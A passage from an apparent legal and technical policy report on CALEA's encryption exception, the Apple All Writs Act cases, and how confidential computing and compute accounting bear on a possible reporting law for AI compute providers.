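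Prosecutors do not report who supplied the encryption or who held the keys, and this is the most serious gap for judging CALEA. The figures therefore do not show how many of the 486 unreadable wiretaps involved a carrier that had sold encryption without keeping the keys, and how many involved an app outside CALEA. If most involved apps, repealing the exception for carriers would have made little difference. The figures also do not show how investigators read the other 39. A carrier may have decrypted some of them under its CALEA duty, but officers may also have found the messages on seized phones.

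### Attempts to change the exception

The FBI returned to encryption within a few years, as it had planned. Hurwitz lists proposals that the FBI championed in 1997, 2010, 2013 and 2016, all of which failed. The later ones would have covered companies well beyond telephone carriers. Those that dealt with encryption directly mostly kept the rule that a company is responsible only for encryption it has supplied, but they would no longer have let the company choose not to hold the keys.

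The 2010 plan did this most plainly. According to MPR News' *US would make Internet wiretaps easier* (2010), relaying a New York Times report, any service that offered encrypted messages would have had to be able to unscramble them. Makers of peer-to-peer software, which connects users directly without a central server, would have had to redesign their products to allow interception. Foreign providers doing business in the United States would have needed an American office that could carry out intercepts. The carrier in the table above whose handsets keep their own keys would have gone from having no duty to breaking the law. Dempsey, still at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the government wanted to "turn back the clock" and make internet services work like the old telephone system.

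That plan had not become law by 2013. ZwillGen's *DOJ Proposal for CALEA Expansion is Back* (2013), a law firm's commentary, reported that the Justice Department now intended to leave CALEA's wording unchanged and instead seek stronger penalties for companies that failed to carry out wiretap orders. Fines still unpaid after 90 days would double daily, according to Reason (2013). Companies could choose their own method as long as it produced the data, and smaller firms would be exempt from the fines.

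The proposed fines would have left CALEA's encryption exception in force but made it less useful. A messaging company is not a carrier, so it could not have relied on the exception when a court fined it for handing over unreadable messages. Companies could have chosen their own method of complying, but that would have helped little if their encryption ruled out every method. The effect would have depended largely on whether the final bill excused companies that had no keys.

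Lawfare's *Susan Landau on Obama Administration's New Wiretapping Proposal* noted a May 2013 New York Times report that the White House was "on the verge of backing" the plan, but the plan went no further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's history, *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994*, describes the FBI in 2014 as calling for a national "discussion" about encryption instead. In October 2015 FBI director James Comey told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation for the time being. Robert Litt, the senior lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, thought Congress might become more receptive after an attack in which encryption had clearly hindered the police.

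A mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, that December led to a public dispute between the FBI and Apple over a locked iPhone, and Congress took up the subject again. In March 2016 Fortune's *Senate to Propose Civil Penalties for Uncooperative Tech Companies* (2016) reported plans to penalise companies that refused court orders to help investigators reach encrypted data. The following month Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein released a discussion draft of the Compliance with Court Orders Act. If a company's own product had scrambled data sought under a court order, the draft would have required the company to deliver the data in intelligible form or give the technical help needed to make it so. This duty would have applied regardless of other laws, including CALEA.

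The Burr-Feinstein draft kept a version of CALEA's limit on design mandates, giving officials no power to require or prohibit a specific design. But companies could have chosen only among systems that let them recover the data, which ruled out any design that kept the keys only on the handset. The senators never introduced the draft as a bill.

Hurwitz, writing a year later, considered a narrower rule for mass-market services above a certain size. They would have to either forgo strong end-to-end encryption or keep the ability to disclose unencrypted content, while smaller services would be exempt. Such a rule would cover most ordinary users. Determined criminals could move to a small service or write their own software, so the rule's value would depend on how many of them did.

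The Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act of 2020 also set a size threshold. It would have required device makers and online services with more than a million American customers to be able to decrypt both stored data and intercepted communications, unless an unrelated company's independent actions made that technically impossible. A carrier of that size could no longer have avoided decryption by leaving the keys with its customers. Republican senators Lindsey Graham, Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn introduced the bill in June 2020. It died in the Judiciary Committee, and Representative Ann Wagner's House version, introduced in July, also died in committee, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act* (2020).

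Opponents objected throughout that a thief could steal a key kept for the police. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 briefing accepts that any such access adds a potential vulnerability, and notes that researchers have yet to show how to limit access to lawful circumstances. It also notes that many email and cloud companies already keep their customers' keys and can comply with requests from law enforcement. Keeping keys is therefore feasible, and the disagreement is over whether the government should force the added risk on services whose customers have chosen to avoid it.

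These failures do not amount to votes for the exception. Hurwitz warns against inferring what Congress wants from bills it did not pass, and notes that bills to protect encryption have also failed. One of them, introduced in 1996, would have affirmed Americans' right to use and sell encryption.

In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed a requirement that companies keep the ability to decrypt among proposals to expand CALEA. But the Government Publishing Office's March 2026 copy of the U.S. Code contains the full encryption exception in the same words that the House Judiciary Committee approved in 1994.

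## Whether the limits restrain other legal powers: the Apple cases

CALEA's two limits restrict what law enforcement can demand from a company under that law. It is less clear whether they also prevent a court from ordering a company to give the excluded help under another law. The question came up in 2015 and 2016, when the Justice Department asked federal courts to make Apple help open locked iPhones.

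The department relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work if they are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts use it to fill gaps that Congress did not foresee. In 1977, the Supreme Court used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records dialled numbers. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it and whether its help was necessary.

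### The Brooklyn ruling

In June 2014 drug agents seized an iPhone from the home of Jun Feng, a methamphetamine suspect in Queens, New York. They waited more than a year to get a warrant to search it, then could not get past the passcode. Apple could bypass the passcode on that version of its software, and had done so for the government at least 70 times, but it wanted a court order first. In October 2015 the government applied for one to James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn (a junior federal judge who handles warrants and similar matters). Orenstein declined to rule without hearing from Apple. Apple (2015) replied that CALEA had already drawn "the bounds of mandatory law enforcement assistance".

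Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, refused to issue the order. The application easily met two of the All Writs Act's conditions. The order would aid the court's jurisdiction, because the court had issued the warrant, and it was "necessary or appropriate" for carrying the warrant out. The harder question was whether the order was "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

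A court cannot use the All Writs Act to get around the conditions of another statute that already covers a request. The government also conceded that a court cannot issue an order that a federal statute explicitly or implicitly forbids. It thought the Act applied wherever no other statute covered the request or forbade the order. Apple thought the Act also excluded any power that Congress had considered and declined to give.

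Orenstein first assumed that the government was right about this and asked whether CALEA forbade the order. Both sides agreed that CALEA did not require Apple to help. The government said this was because CALEA deals with data "in motion", such as a call passing through a network, while the data on Feng's phone was "at rest". Orenstein found this largely correct but beside the point, because Congress had regulated stored data in other statutes. One of them requires communications and remote computing companies to preserve records at the government's request.

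Together, these laws defined what carriers, information services and other companies had to do for investigators, and none of them required Apple to unlock a phone. Congress had explicitly required companies to help with wiretaps and pen registers, but not with search warrants. CALEA also exempted information services, a category that Orenstein thought "easily encompasses Apple" because of products such as iTunes and iMessage. He concluded that the absence of a duty from such a comprehensive scheme "implies a legislative decision to prohibit the imposition of such a duty", but called the point "a close call".

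This reasoning is weakest where it relies on the exemption. iTunes and iMessage may well be information services, but the government wanted help with a passcode, which is part of neither. The exemption also frees information services only from CALEA's four capability duties. Congress could have excused such companies from preparing for wiretaps without barring courts from ever ordering them to help with a single device.

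Orenstein's other ground accepts Apple's view that a court cannot use the All Writs Act to grant a power that Congress has considered and declined to enact. This ground does not depend on CALEA forbidding anything. Otherwise, Orenstein argued, every member of Congress could vote against a bill allowing orders like this one, and the government could still get the order from a judge. Or Congress could repeal CALEA because it was ruining telephone companies, and a court could impose the same duties again. The federal appeals court that sided with a telephone company against the FBI in 1970 reasoned similarly, refusing an order because Congress had not mentioned any judicial power to require such help.

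To show that Congress had considered the matter, Orenstein listed the 1991 plaintext clause, a 2009 FBI briefing, the bureau's draft amendments extending CALEA to companies like Apple, and several hearings. The government had also filed its application on the day Comey told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation. But the list includes three bills from 2015 that would have stopped the government from forcing companies to give this kind of help, and Congress had not passed those either. If Congress refused the power by not granting it, then it also refused to ban the power by not passing those bills. Orenstein thought judges could learn more from hearings and proposals than from inaction alone, but here the record seems to show that Congress had not made up its mind.

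Orenstein would have refused the order even if the Act had allowed it. Apple had nothing to do with Feng's crimes, and the order would have taken its engineers' time and damaged its customers' trust. The government also hadn't proved that it needed Apple, since it had told another judge in the same district that it had software for bypassing iPhone passcodes. While discussing Apple's connection to the case, Orenstein also cited the design bar, writing that under CALEA agencies cannot "dictate to a private company" how much security to put on its smartphones. This goes further than the statute, which provides only that CALEA itself gives agencies no such power.

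The government took the case to a district judge on March 7, 2016. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, the government told the court on April 22 that someone had supplied the passcode. Three days later Judge Margo Brodie denied the application as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. No higher court reviewed Orenstein's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

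### The San Bernardino order

The San Bernardino dispute began while Orenstein was still considering the Brooklyn application. In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people and injured 22 at a county health department's Christmas party, and later died in a confrontation with police. The FBI had Farook's work iPhone, and the county, which owned the phone, had given permission to search it, but the FBI didn't have the passcode. Too many wrong guesses could make the phone delete the keys needed to read its data.

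On February 16, 2016, the federal court in California ordered Apple, without first hearing from the company, to write software that would remove this protection so that the FBI could keep guessing the passcode. Apple would have had to create a new ability, whereas in the Brooklyn case the government wanted it to use one it already had.

Three days later the government filed a motion to compel Apple to comply, and on February 25 Apple asked the court to cancel the order. The ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software* reported that the company argued that the All Writs Act did not give the court the power to issue the order, and that forcing it to write software violated its right to free speech. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Apple also warned that the software would be a back door that others could exploit on all such phones.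 In a later filing, Apple (2016) added that Congress had "expressly and impliedly rejected through CALEA" the authority the government wanted.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) called the order "modest". It applied to one phone and let Apple choose the least burdensome way to comply. Apple estimated that the work might take as few as six of its 100,000 employees and as little as two weeks. The department blamed the burden on Apple's decision to sell phones that the government could not search even with a warrant.

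The court never ruled on Apple's objections. Shortly before the hearing, set for March 22, the FBI said it was exploring another way into the phone. About a week later, it reported that it had succeeded and withdrew its request. Hurwitz thought the FBI was unlikely to go back to court over the issue, because it had met so much resistance in a case whose facts were so favourable to it.

### Whether CALEA binds a court

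In *CALEA Limits the All Writs Act and Protects the Security of Apple's Phones*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Albert Gidari argued that CALEA should have ended the San Bernardino case at once. He reasoned that Apple makes telecommunications equipment, so CALEA bars the government from requiring it to adopt a specific design, including the design of a phone's security. In his view, an order to write software that defeats that security is such a requirement, and a court cannot issue it because the All Writs Act cannot supply a power that another statute withholds.

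Even some of Apple's allies doubted that the bar protects phone makers. AVG Technologies et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae AVG Technologies* (2016), which a security company and several internet firms and trade groups filed in support of Apple, distinguished telecommunications equipment from devices that customers own. According to a footnote, Congress chose not to regulate makers of customers' devices and therefore did not give them CALEA's protection against forced decryption.

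It is also uncertain whether the court had ordered a design. The Justice Department argued with some support that it had not, because Apple could choose its own method, as under a performance standard. Gidari answered that Apple could write the workaround once and use it on every iPhone, which made it a design change even if the government wanted it for only one. But CALEA's bar concerns designs "to be adopted by" a manufacturer, and a company that writes a tool for one seized phone while selling the same product as before has not obviously adopted a new design. Gidari's point would be stronger if such orders became so common that Apple had to maintain the tool permanently.

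The last step is the most doubtful, because the bar limits only what can be required under CALEA, and a judge who acts under the All Writs Act is not using CALEA. Gidari recognised this difficulty in *More CALEA and Why It Trumps the FBI's All Writs Act Order*, and wrote that it would have been "more honest" for the government to argue that CALEA left other powers open. But Gidari considered that argument circular. Congress had rejected a version of CALEA that would have kept untappable services off the market, and it would make little sense to let a company build a secure product if any court could then order the company to make it insecure. Congress also would not have needed CALEA if the All Writs Act already let courts demand back doors.

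That last claim does not follow. CALEA makes every carrier prepare for wiretaps before anyone asks for one, whereas the San Bernardino order concerned a single phone and an existing warrant. Congress could have wanted the general duty even if it believed courts could already order help in individual cases.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), as quoted by Gidari, made the simpler argument that CALEA was "entirely inapplicable" because Apple was not acting as a carrier and the FBI wanted stored data, not a live interception. That is true of the capability duties and the encryption exception, which both concern carriers. But the design bar also protects manufacturers and is not limited to interception, and Gidari complained that the government had left it out of its brief. If the bar means only that CALEA itself grants no power to dictate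 design, however, the government could win without showing that the bar was inapplicable.

Hurwitz reaches much the same conclusion as the government and calls the idea that CALEA excused Apple from helping "unequivocally wrong". Hurwitz reads CALEA as covering carriers and information in transit, and argues that it "says nothing at all" about devices that individuals control. On this reading, the government's access to those devices depends mainly on the Constitution's protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. Hurwitz also says CALEA puts no obligations on equipment makers, which is slightly too strong because section 1005 requires them to supply the features carriers need.

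Hurwitz also points out that CALEA left the older duty to assist with wiretaps in place. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that CALEA's requirements were "in addition to" that duty. Congress therefore did not intend CALEA as a complete list of what even a telephone carrier must do, which makes it harder to treat the Act as a complete list of Apple's duties.

Hurwitz still allows that CALEA could indirectly support either side. One could infer from its specific exemptions that Congress is comfortable with courts compelling help wherever no exemption applies, or from its narrowness that courts need specific permission from Congress before they compel anything. The wording favours the government on the narrow question, because neither limit expressly forbids a court to act under another law. A judge who agreed with Orenstein about implied refusals could still rule against the government.

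### What a compute statute would need to add

Suppose Congress required compute providers to report large AI workloads and copied CALEA's two limits into the law. A tenant encrypts its workload, and the provider reports what it can without the keys. Investigators then get a warrant for the tenant's data and ask a court, under the All Writs Act, to order the provider to write software that captures the keys.

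The provider would cite the copied limits. They would not help it on Hurwitz's reading, because they would restrict only demands made under the reporting law, but they would decide the case in its favour on Gidari's. A judge following Orenstein would look at the surrounding statutes and at what Congress had considered and declined to do. A new law on compute might have few related statutes around it, so a judge could infer less from its silence than from CALEA's. The copied wording would also do little to stop another agency from demanding a particular design under its own powers, for example as a condition of an export licence for processors.

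Congress could settle the matter with an express clause such as this:

> If this section withholds a power over a compute provider or relieves the provider of a duty, no federal court or agency may exercise that power or impose that duty under any other law, including section 1651 of title 28.

Section 1651 is the All Writs Act. The clause turns a statement about one statute into a prohibition, and the government conceded in the Brooklyn case that a court cannot order what a statute prohibits. A later Congress could still repeal the clause, which would need additional wording to cover state courts and agencies.

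The government would lose the ability to obtain orders like the one in San Bernardino. Investigators might have a warrant and strong evidence that a tenant was using its workload to plan an attack. Even if six of the provider's engineers could write the necessary software in two weeks, the court would have to refuse to order it. In both Apple cases the government eventually got into the phone without the company's help, but only because someone supplied the passcode to Feng's phone and the FBI found another way into Farook's, and it could not count on either happening again.

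A narrower clause would forbid orders to create a new ability but let courts order a provider to use one it already has. The government drew a similar line in Brooklyn, where it stressed that it was not asking Apple to develop anything. The clause would still allow orders like the one sought in Brooklyn, though they might not stay useful for long. Apple told Orenstein that it could not bypass the passcode on phones running later versions of its software, and a compute provider could likewise redesign its service to remove the ability a court would order it to use.

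Congress could instead state that nothing in the reporting law limits any other federal power. Providers would then know that the limits protected them only from demands under that law. Leaving the question open might make the bill easier to pass, because each side could expect to win later in court, but providers would have to design their systems without knowing how the courts would rule.

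## What confidential computing hides from the owner of the machines

Apple designed the locked iPhones, so it could have written software to weaken their protection. With confidential computing, a compute provider may be less able to help investigators. It owns the machines, but the processor manufacturer supplies the protection, and the tenant can keep the keys.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

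Data is at rest when it sits on a disk, in transit when it travels over a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. Cloud providers already routinely encrypt data at rest and in transit, according to *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, an overview of confidential computing.

Data is harder to protect in use than in storage or transit, because a processor ordinarily has to work on it unencrypted. A language model answers a query by turning the user's words into numbers and multiplying them by its weights, the numbers fixed by training. An ordinary program first decrypts both the words and the weights into the machine's memory. The provider could read them there through its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several tenants. A technician with the right equipment and access to the building could also read them.

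Chipmakers addressed this by adding trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas inside a processor. RAND's short guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. General-purpose processors had this feature first, but most AI work runs on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Protecting a tenant's model on the general-purpose processor does little good if the model is readable once it reaches an accelerator. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, added the protection with its H100 chip.

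### A confidential job from start to finish

Suppose an AI company, the tenant, rents a server from a provider to answer its customers' queries. The tenant encrypts its model's weights and puts the encrypted files in the provider's storage. It leaves the key with a key service, a program that releases keys only under conditions the tenant has set.

Each chip leaves the factory with a unique secret number, which it uses to sign documents. The chipmaker has issued a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures without learning the secret.

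Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describe much the same sequence from here:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.
2. The processor measures the code as it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters even one character of the code.
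3. The hardware signs an attestation that includes the measurement. The accelerator signs a separate report about itself. The attestation also carries a new public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected area.
4. The tenant's key service checks the signatures against the chipmakers' certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the new public key and sends it. The message crosses the provider's network, but only the protected area can open it.
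6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the journey to the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts them in its own protected memory and begins answering queries.

| Step | What the provider holds | What the chipmaker holds | What the tenant holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | The machine and the encrypted model | The key that signs chip certificates | The model's key and its own copy of the weights |
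| 2. Measurement | Often a readable copy of the start-up code | Nothing from the job | The measurement it expects |
| 3. Attestation | The chip, but not the secret number inside it | The chip's public key | Nothing new |
| 4. Check | Nothing new | The certificates it publishes | The attestation |
| 5. Key release | An encrypted copy of the key, in passing | Nothing from the job | The key and, ideally, a log of its release |
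| 6. Decryption | The encrypted model and encrypted traffic between chips | Nothing from the job | The working model and possibly its users' queries |

If a court ordered the provider to write software that captures the keys, the check in step 4 would stop that software from getting them. If the provider added the code to the virtual machine, the measurement would change and the key service would not release the key. If it ran the job on an unprotected machine instead, it could not produce a valid attestation. The provider can still shut the job down, and it can see how many machines the tenant is using and for how long.

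The start-up code is often not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that loads whatever model it receives and whose source code the parties can inspect. The provider would then know which program is running, but not which model. In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine also fetches and unpacks the application inside the protected area, where the provider cannot inspect it.

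The location of the key service matters more. The provider's own service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who took over the provider or the tenant's account could rewrite the release policy and decrypt the model. A tenant can instead run the service on its own machine, where it must secure the keys itself, or inside the protected area, which is difficult to engineer. A provider that runs the key service has more control over the keys than the table shows, which could matter to any duty to decrypt.

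A tenant may also not want to rely on the provider to check the attestation. Google Cloud announced in *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) that customers of one of its confidential services can now have Intel do this before their keys are released. The tenant must still trust the chipmaker to certify only genuine chips and to give the provider no access to the secret numbers inside them. This is a bigger concern when the provider designs the hardware itself, because the tenant then depends on one company for both the machine and its protection. Researchers have also shown weaknesses in this kind of hardware, so the protection is conditional.

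### Customer-held keys, bare machines and homomorphic encryption

Confidential computing differs from the older practice of letting customers hold their own storage keys. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal note, describes how customers of Microsoft and Amazon can keep their keys to themselves, so that the provider cannot read their stored files. But a customer that processes the files on an ordinary virtual machine has to decrypt them there, where the provider's hypervisor can access the plaintext. Holding the keys barely affects processing speed, since the processor works on plaintext as usual. The main burden is looking after the keys, because a customer that loses them also loses the data.

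A tenant can avoid the hypervisor by renting a bare machine, a whole physical server on which it installs its own operating system. The provider agrees not to look inside. Data in use is not encrypted, so encryption doesn't slow the work, but the tenant must pay for the entire server even if it needs only part of one. It must also trust the provider to keep its promise, since the provider still owns the hardware and controls the building.

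Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no employee can reach customers' data, and its service terms guarantee this. Lu notes that staff can do maintenance only through a limited set of commands, none of which can read customer data. An independent firm has reviewed Amazon's controls, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that such controls can be hard for outsiders to verify. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* compares Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's product for isolating sensitive code, to designs with a weaker threat model, in which the tenant still has to trust the hypervisor.

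Confidential computing can also run on bare-metal servers. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of the most advanced models run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The service uses hardware isolation and attestation, so the developer doesn't have to rely only on the provider's assurances.

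Homomorphic encryption hides data most completely, because the processor never decrypts it. The tenant wouldn't have to trust the chipmaker to keep its data secret. A toy version encrypts a number by multiplying it by a secret key. If the key is 7, the tenant sends 21 and 35 in place of 3 and 5. The provider adds them and returns 56, and the tenant divides by 7 to get 8. A cipher this simple is easy to break, and secure versions need far more computation for each operation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the method was not yet mature enough for AI at the scale and speed required, and it still takes too much computation to be practical for a large model.

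### How much confidential computing slows AI down

How much confidential computing slows computation depends heavily on the software and the type of work. In an early test on the H100 accelerator, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most language model queries in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. The accelerator itself lost almost no speed. Most of the delay came from moving data between it and the main processor.

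Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger penalty. They ran two models on a rented Google Cloud machine with a single H100, and confidential computing reduced total output by about 15 and 17 percent. The paper reports these losses as 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides them by the confidential machine's output instead of the ordinary machine's. Answers also took 22 to 28 percent longer to begin. The researchers advise companies with similar machines to start by reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity.

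The most detailed measurements are on the B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each job on one server with eight B200s, with the protection on and off. Inference, or answering queries, lost only about 1 to 3 percent of its output with tuned software, but the loss could reach 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they also published the high ones.

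The researchers found that one of the two causes of the slowdown is the encrypted channel between the main processor and the accelerator, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. They wrote a test program that imitated a language model and needed about 181 instructions for each step of its output. When the program sent the instructions one at a time, confidential computing lengthened a step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When it bundled them all together, a step took 2.6 milliseconds with confidential computing and 2.5 without it.

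The other cause is traffic between accelerators, which the chips must also encrypt. Better software cannot remove the resulting loss of performance, though dividing the model differently can reduce it. The accelerators exchange much more data while reading a query than while writing the answer, so the percentage loss is largest for short answers. With tuned software, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 1 percent for answers of 2,048.

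NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance in its blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. That figure agrees with the best inference results on the B200, but a customer using standard software could get much less.

Confidential computing slows training because the accelerators have to share their corrections to the model at every step. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight B200s took about 10 to 13 percent longer in confidential mode. One model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95. When they trained it with a less precise number format, which normally saves time, the slowdown rose to 24 percent.

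An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a far worse slowdown. Across a range of models trained on four accelerators, each training step took on average 8.68 times as long with the protection on. The worst case was GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, at 41.6 times as long. The accelerators were exchanging their corrections in many small packets and had to encrypt and authenticate every one. With larger packets, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell to about 3 times. Better hardware alone cannot account for the gap between these results and the B200 figures, because the two studies used different models and divided the work differently.

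### Who uses it

The three largest cloud companies all sell some form of confidential computing. When a Microsoft customer switches it on, Microsoft cannot read the customer's unencrypted data, according to Lu. Lee and colleagues noted in 2025 that Microsoft had recently begun offering protected virtual machines with NVIDIA accelerators. Wang and colleagues report that Google has offered protected machines with the H100, but only with one accelerator each. In June 2026 Google added a preview of protected machines with a Blackwell accelerator in every region that has the ordinary version. Lugani and Narjala present these as suitable for inference and for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

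Google is also extending the protection to its own accelerators. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 on the TPU 8tx, an inference product and the first confidential version of Google's TPU. Google paired it with a main processor from AMD instead of its own, probably because, according to TechRadar, Google's audited confidential software runs only on the type of processor that AMD and Intel make. The choice also means the tenant does not depend on Google for every protected chip.

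AI companies have begun to use the technology in their own services. In September 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere added it to Model Vault, which runs models for business customers. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can now see a customer's data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere plans to publish the software so that independent auditors can check that nothing logs or leaks the data. With this arrangement, even the tenant that runs the model could not show investigators what its users had asked.

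Apple is doing something similar with Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from users' devices. Google now hosts part of it on machines that combine confidential computing from Intel and NVIDIA.

### Whether the largest training runs are confidential

These services mainly answer queries or adjust finished models. No developer appears to have announced training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training out of their design guide, although they consider confidential computing relevant to it.

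Much of the difficulty lies in linking machines together. Frontier training uses thousands of accelerators, far more than fit in one server. Normally an accelerator can send data straight to the network, but on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode forces the data through the main processor at each end, over an encrypted channel that carries only about 10 gigabytes a second. They did not measure training across several servers, so their figure of 10 to 13 percent more training time is probably too low for a frontier run. Even that much extra time would add $100 million to $130 million to a $1 billion bill for renting the machines.

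NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, should help. VentureBeat reported that it is the first system to extend the protection across a whole rack, encrypting every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 main processors. Partners were due to start selling it in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. A frontier run would still need many racks. A new industry standard would let accelerators and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but Asad and Grunseid could not test it because their system did not yet support it.

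If Congress passed a reporting law now, providers would therefore encounter confidential computing mostly when hosting inference. A provider hosting a frontier training run could probably still see into the machines, unless a contract forbade it. That may change, because developers have a strong reason to protect their weights from theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for models whose theft would be especially dangerous. They add that the owner of such a model may want to keep its weights inside protected hardware from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't access them.

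## What can be established without decrypting

A provider hosting a confidential workload is in much the same position as a carrier handling an encrypted call. The carrier must still supply any call-identifying information that is reasonably available, but the FCC's rule, reproduced by FindLaw, excuses it if doing so would leave it "unduly burdened with network modifications".

A carrier knows the dialled number because it has to connect the call. Similarly, a compute provider knows who rented the machines for each job, how many chips they used and for how long, because it has to send a bill. The equivalent of the call's content is the tenant's code, training data, weights and queries.

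A rental record is less direct evidence than a dialled number, which identifies whom a suspect called. The rental record shows how much computing a tenant could have done, but not whether the tenant used it to train a large model. The provider has to infer that from other evidence, or the tenant has to disclose it.

### What providers already record

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that providers can work out a workload's type and size from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. They read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. The table combines their findings with the likely effect of confidential computing.

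| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Does confidential computing hide it? | How could a tenant mislead the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | No | Give a false identity |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | No | Split the job among several providers |
| Power use, volume of traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | No | Change how the job runs, usually at a cost in speed |
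| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Often, because the tenant's own software reads it | Change how the job runs or report false readings |
| Code, data, weights | No | Yes | Not applicable |

Records of identity, billing, power and network traffic would pass CALEA's test of reasonable availability, because providers already keep them. Readings from inside the chips would pass only for providers that already collect them. A provider that had to fit new sensors to thousands of machines could argue that this was an undue modification. To get those readings, Congress would have to impose a capability duty that went further than CALEA's second duty.

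Customers can fake their identity more easily than their bill. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the extra checks that banks make on high-risk customers, such as investigating who ultimately owns a company. These checks would be too expensive to run on every cloud account, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

### Estimating the size of a workload

Heim and colleagues call measuring a customer's total computing "compute accounting". The simplest version needs only the bill and an assumption about utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves.

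Suppose a tenant rents 10,000 accelerators for 90 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of NVIDIA's H100 in a common 16-bit number format, and utilisation is 40 percent. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's duties for such models have applied since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26. If the whole rental went into one model, its training would take three times the European threshold and less than a third of the Californian one. Both laws put their duties on the developer, so a provider's estimate would serve as a check on what the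 developer reports.

The provider may not know the utilisation of a confidential workload, but in this example utilisation hardly affects which thresholds the total crosses. Anything above 13 percent would put the total over the European threshold, and even 100 percent would give 7.8 × 10^25 operations, still below California's. The number format matters more, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and a tenant that used them could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations at 64 percent utilisation. Power readings can help narrow the range, although power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

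Small differences in assumptions can change the answer considerably. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, whereas the formula above gives about 38,000. A law requiring this calculation would therefore have to specify which rated speed and utilisation to assume, or two providers could reach different conclusions about identical jobs.

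The estimate is an upper limit on any single training run the tenant carried out on those machines, because the tenant may also have trained several smaller models, answered users' queries or left the chips idle. But a training run may span several rentals. A developer could, for example, use 40,000 chips for 30 days at each of four providers in turn, moving its partly trained model each time. Each provider would count about 4 × 10^25 operations, below a 10^26 threshold, although the full run would come to 1.7 × 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. In this example, each provider could see that the tenant was working fast enough to reach 10^26 in 72 days.

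### Telling training from other work

The number of chips is a strong clue to the type of job. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run uses tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. A service that answers users' queries must constantly exchange data with the outside world.

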